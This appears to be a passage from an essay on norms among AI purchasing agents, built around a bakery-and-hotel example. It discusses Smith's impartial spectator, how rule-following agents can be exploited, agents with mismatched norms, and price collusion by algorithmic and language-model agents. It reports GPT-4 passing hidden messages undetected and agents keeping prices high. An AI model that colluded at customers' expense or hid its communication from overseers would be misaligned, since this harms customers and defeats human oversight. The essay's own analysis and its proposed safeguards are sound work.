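Both experiments use arbitrary rules so that models can't rely on what they have read. This also removes the information that matters most to Vernon Smith, namely who gains or loses from an action, because saying "brimble" does little to help or hurt anyone. Models might more easily learn a rule about returning favours, since they could see whom it helps. Until someone tests this, firms would do better to state their rules than to expect counterparts to work them out.

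### An AI system as the impartial spectator

In *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, Tomczak (2023) suggests that people could consult an AI system as an outside judge of their conduct. The system could draw on more societies and circumstances than any one person knows. He also imagines a decision-making AI that consults specialised moral agents within itself. The hotel's agent could do something similar by having a second model, which isn't told which firm it serves, judge whether leaving the bakery's load behind would be fair.

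Tomczak raises serious doubts about his own idea. The system may inherit the biases of the society that produced its data, and it has no emotions, so it can't sympathise. If it disagrees with a person's own spectator, there may be no way to tell which judgement is better justified. Advice also doesn't give an agent a motive to follow it. People heed Adam Smith's spectator because they want to deserve its approval, but the hotel's agent could read the second model's verdict and ignore it. The proposal would be more useful if the hotel required its agent to follow the verdict.

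### Exploiting agents that follow rules

Dishonest counterparts can learn from a published rule what they can get away with. If the bakery's agent always helps with weddings, others will make up weddings to get its help. If the hotel's agent always returns favours, someone will send it a gift worth $5 and ask for a $150 delivery. A person who falls for this loses once, but a firm may run thousands of copies of the same agent, and a trick that costs $200 would cost $2 million if it worked on 10,000 of them.

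People are also vulnerable to misleading labels. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people who scored higher on honesty and humility became willing to accept a bribe when the experimenters called it a "cooperation act". An agent that learns from its users can also pick up bad rules, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 when a group of users deliberately taught it to speak offensively. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whether the people teaching a norm are trustworthy and testing new norms before an agent acts on them.

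The hotel's agent can best defend itself by checking the payoffs rather than relying on the label. It could return only favours it had asked for, and never spend more than the favour was worth to the hotel. The bakery could limit how much its agent gives away to strangers and lower the limit after a betrayal. These conditions complicate the rule, but unlike Hume's knave, the agents wouldn't make exceptions when nobody can see.

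### Agents from different communities

Two well-meaning agents can also fail to coordinate because they learned different rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a case study in which one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both aimed to let the ambulance through, so knowing each other's aims didn't help.

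Purchasing agents have more time than drivers and can declare their rules before dealing. But they may still disagree about which rule should apply. The hotel may regard free transport as a courtesy, while the bakery's industry treats such gifts as bribes. A cautious solution is to do only what both sets of rules allow, though this prevents some harmless favours.

Agents could also develop norms that neither firm would accept. Leibo and colleagues warn that norms may drift away from human values if machines learn them mainly from one another and people can't sanction the machines. The firms should therefore be able to see and reject the norms their agents adopt.

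### Kindness at someone else's expense

The most difficult hazard is that agents may cooperate too well. The bakery's and hotel's agents might trade favours that cost their firms more than they bring in. Two sellers' agents might also keep their prices high, each declining to undercut the other in return for the same restraint. This looks like gratitude between the sellers, but it makes their customers pay more.

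*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes collusion as generally meaning secretive cooperation at others' expense. It reports that pricing algorithms, which German petrol stations began adopting in 2017, raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and 9% across all markets with competition. The report treats this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, but the evidence is indirect, since better demand forecasts could also raise margins.

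*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms keep prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found such prices in a simulated market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Competition there should push prices down to roughly the cost of supplying the goods.

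Language models that set a price every period and saw a full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices for the next block of periods moved towards the competitive price. The two designs differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered, but the comparison shows that inspecting a model and its instructions isn't enough to predict whether customers will pay more.

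Bichler and colleagues avoid calling this collusion because the word has a legal meaning. The high prices don't show that the models were following a rule of returning kindness, since a selfish seller may also choose not to undercut a rival to avoid a price war. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real competitors will differ.

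Similarity between agents may itself encourage cooperation. An agent facing a copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so both should cooperate. Such cooperation would be welcome between the bakery and the hotel but not between two sellers setting prices.

Reading the agents' messages may not reveal what they are doing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites an experiment with two old models in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the less capable GPT-3.5.

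Checking who gains and who loses is probably more reliable. Each firm can add up what its agent's favours have cost and brought in. Outsiders' interests are no harder to know than the firms' own, because everyone knows that customers prefer lower prices. An agent that counts customers among the people it can hurt knows enough to see that keeping prices high harms them.

But the agent can't rule out every action that hurts someone, because cutting prices hurts rival sellers. It needs a rule about which losses count as injuries, and competition law supplies part of one. Such a rule could allow the bakery's agent to swap delivery slots with the hotel but forbid it to coordinate prices with another bakery.

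The remedies for mistrust can make this hazard worse. Verified identities and shared records would help the hotel's agent recognise a favour, but they could also help two sellers reassure each other that neither will cut prices. Firms could share details of a particular favour with the counterpart and keep their price histories from competitors, but auditors would need access to both.
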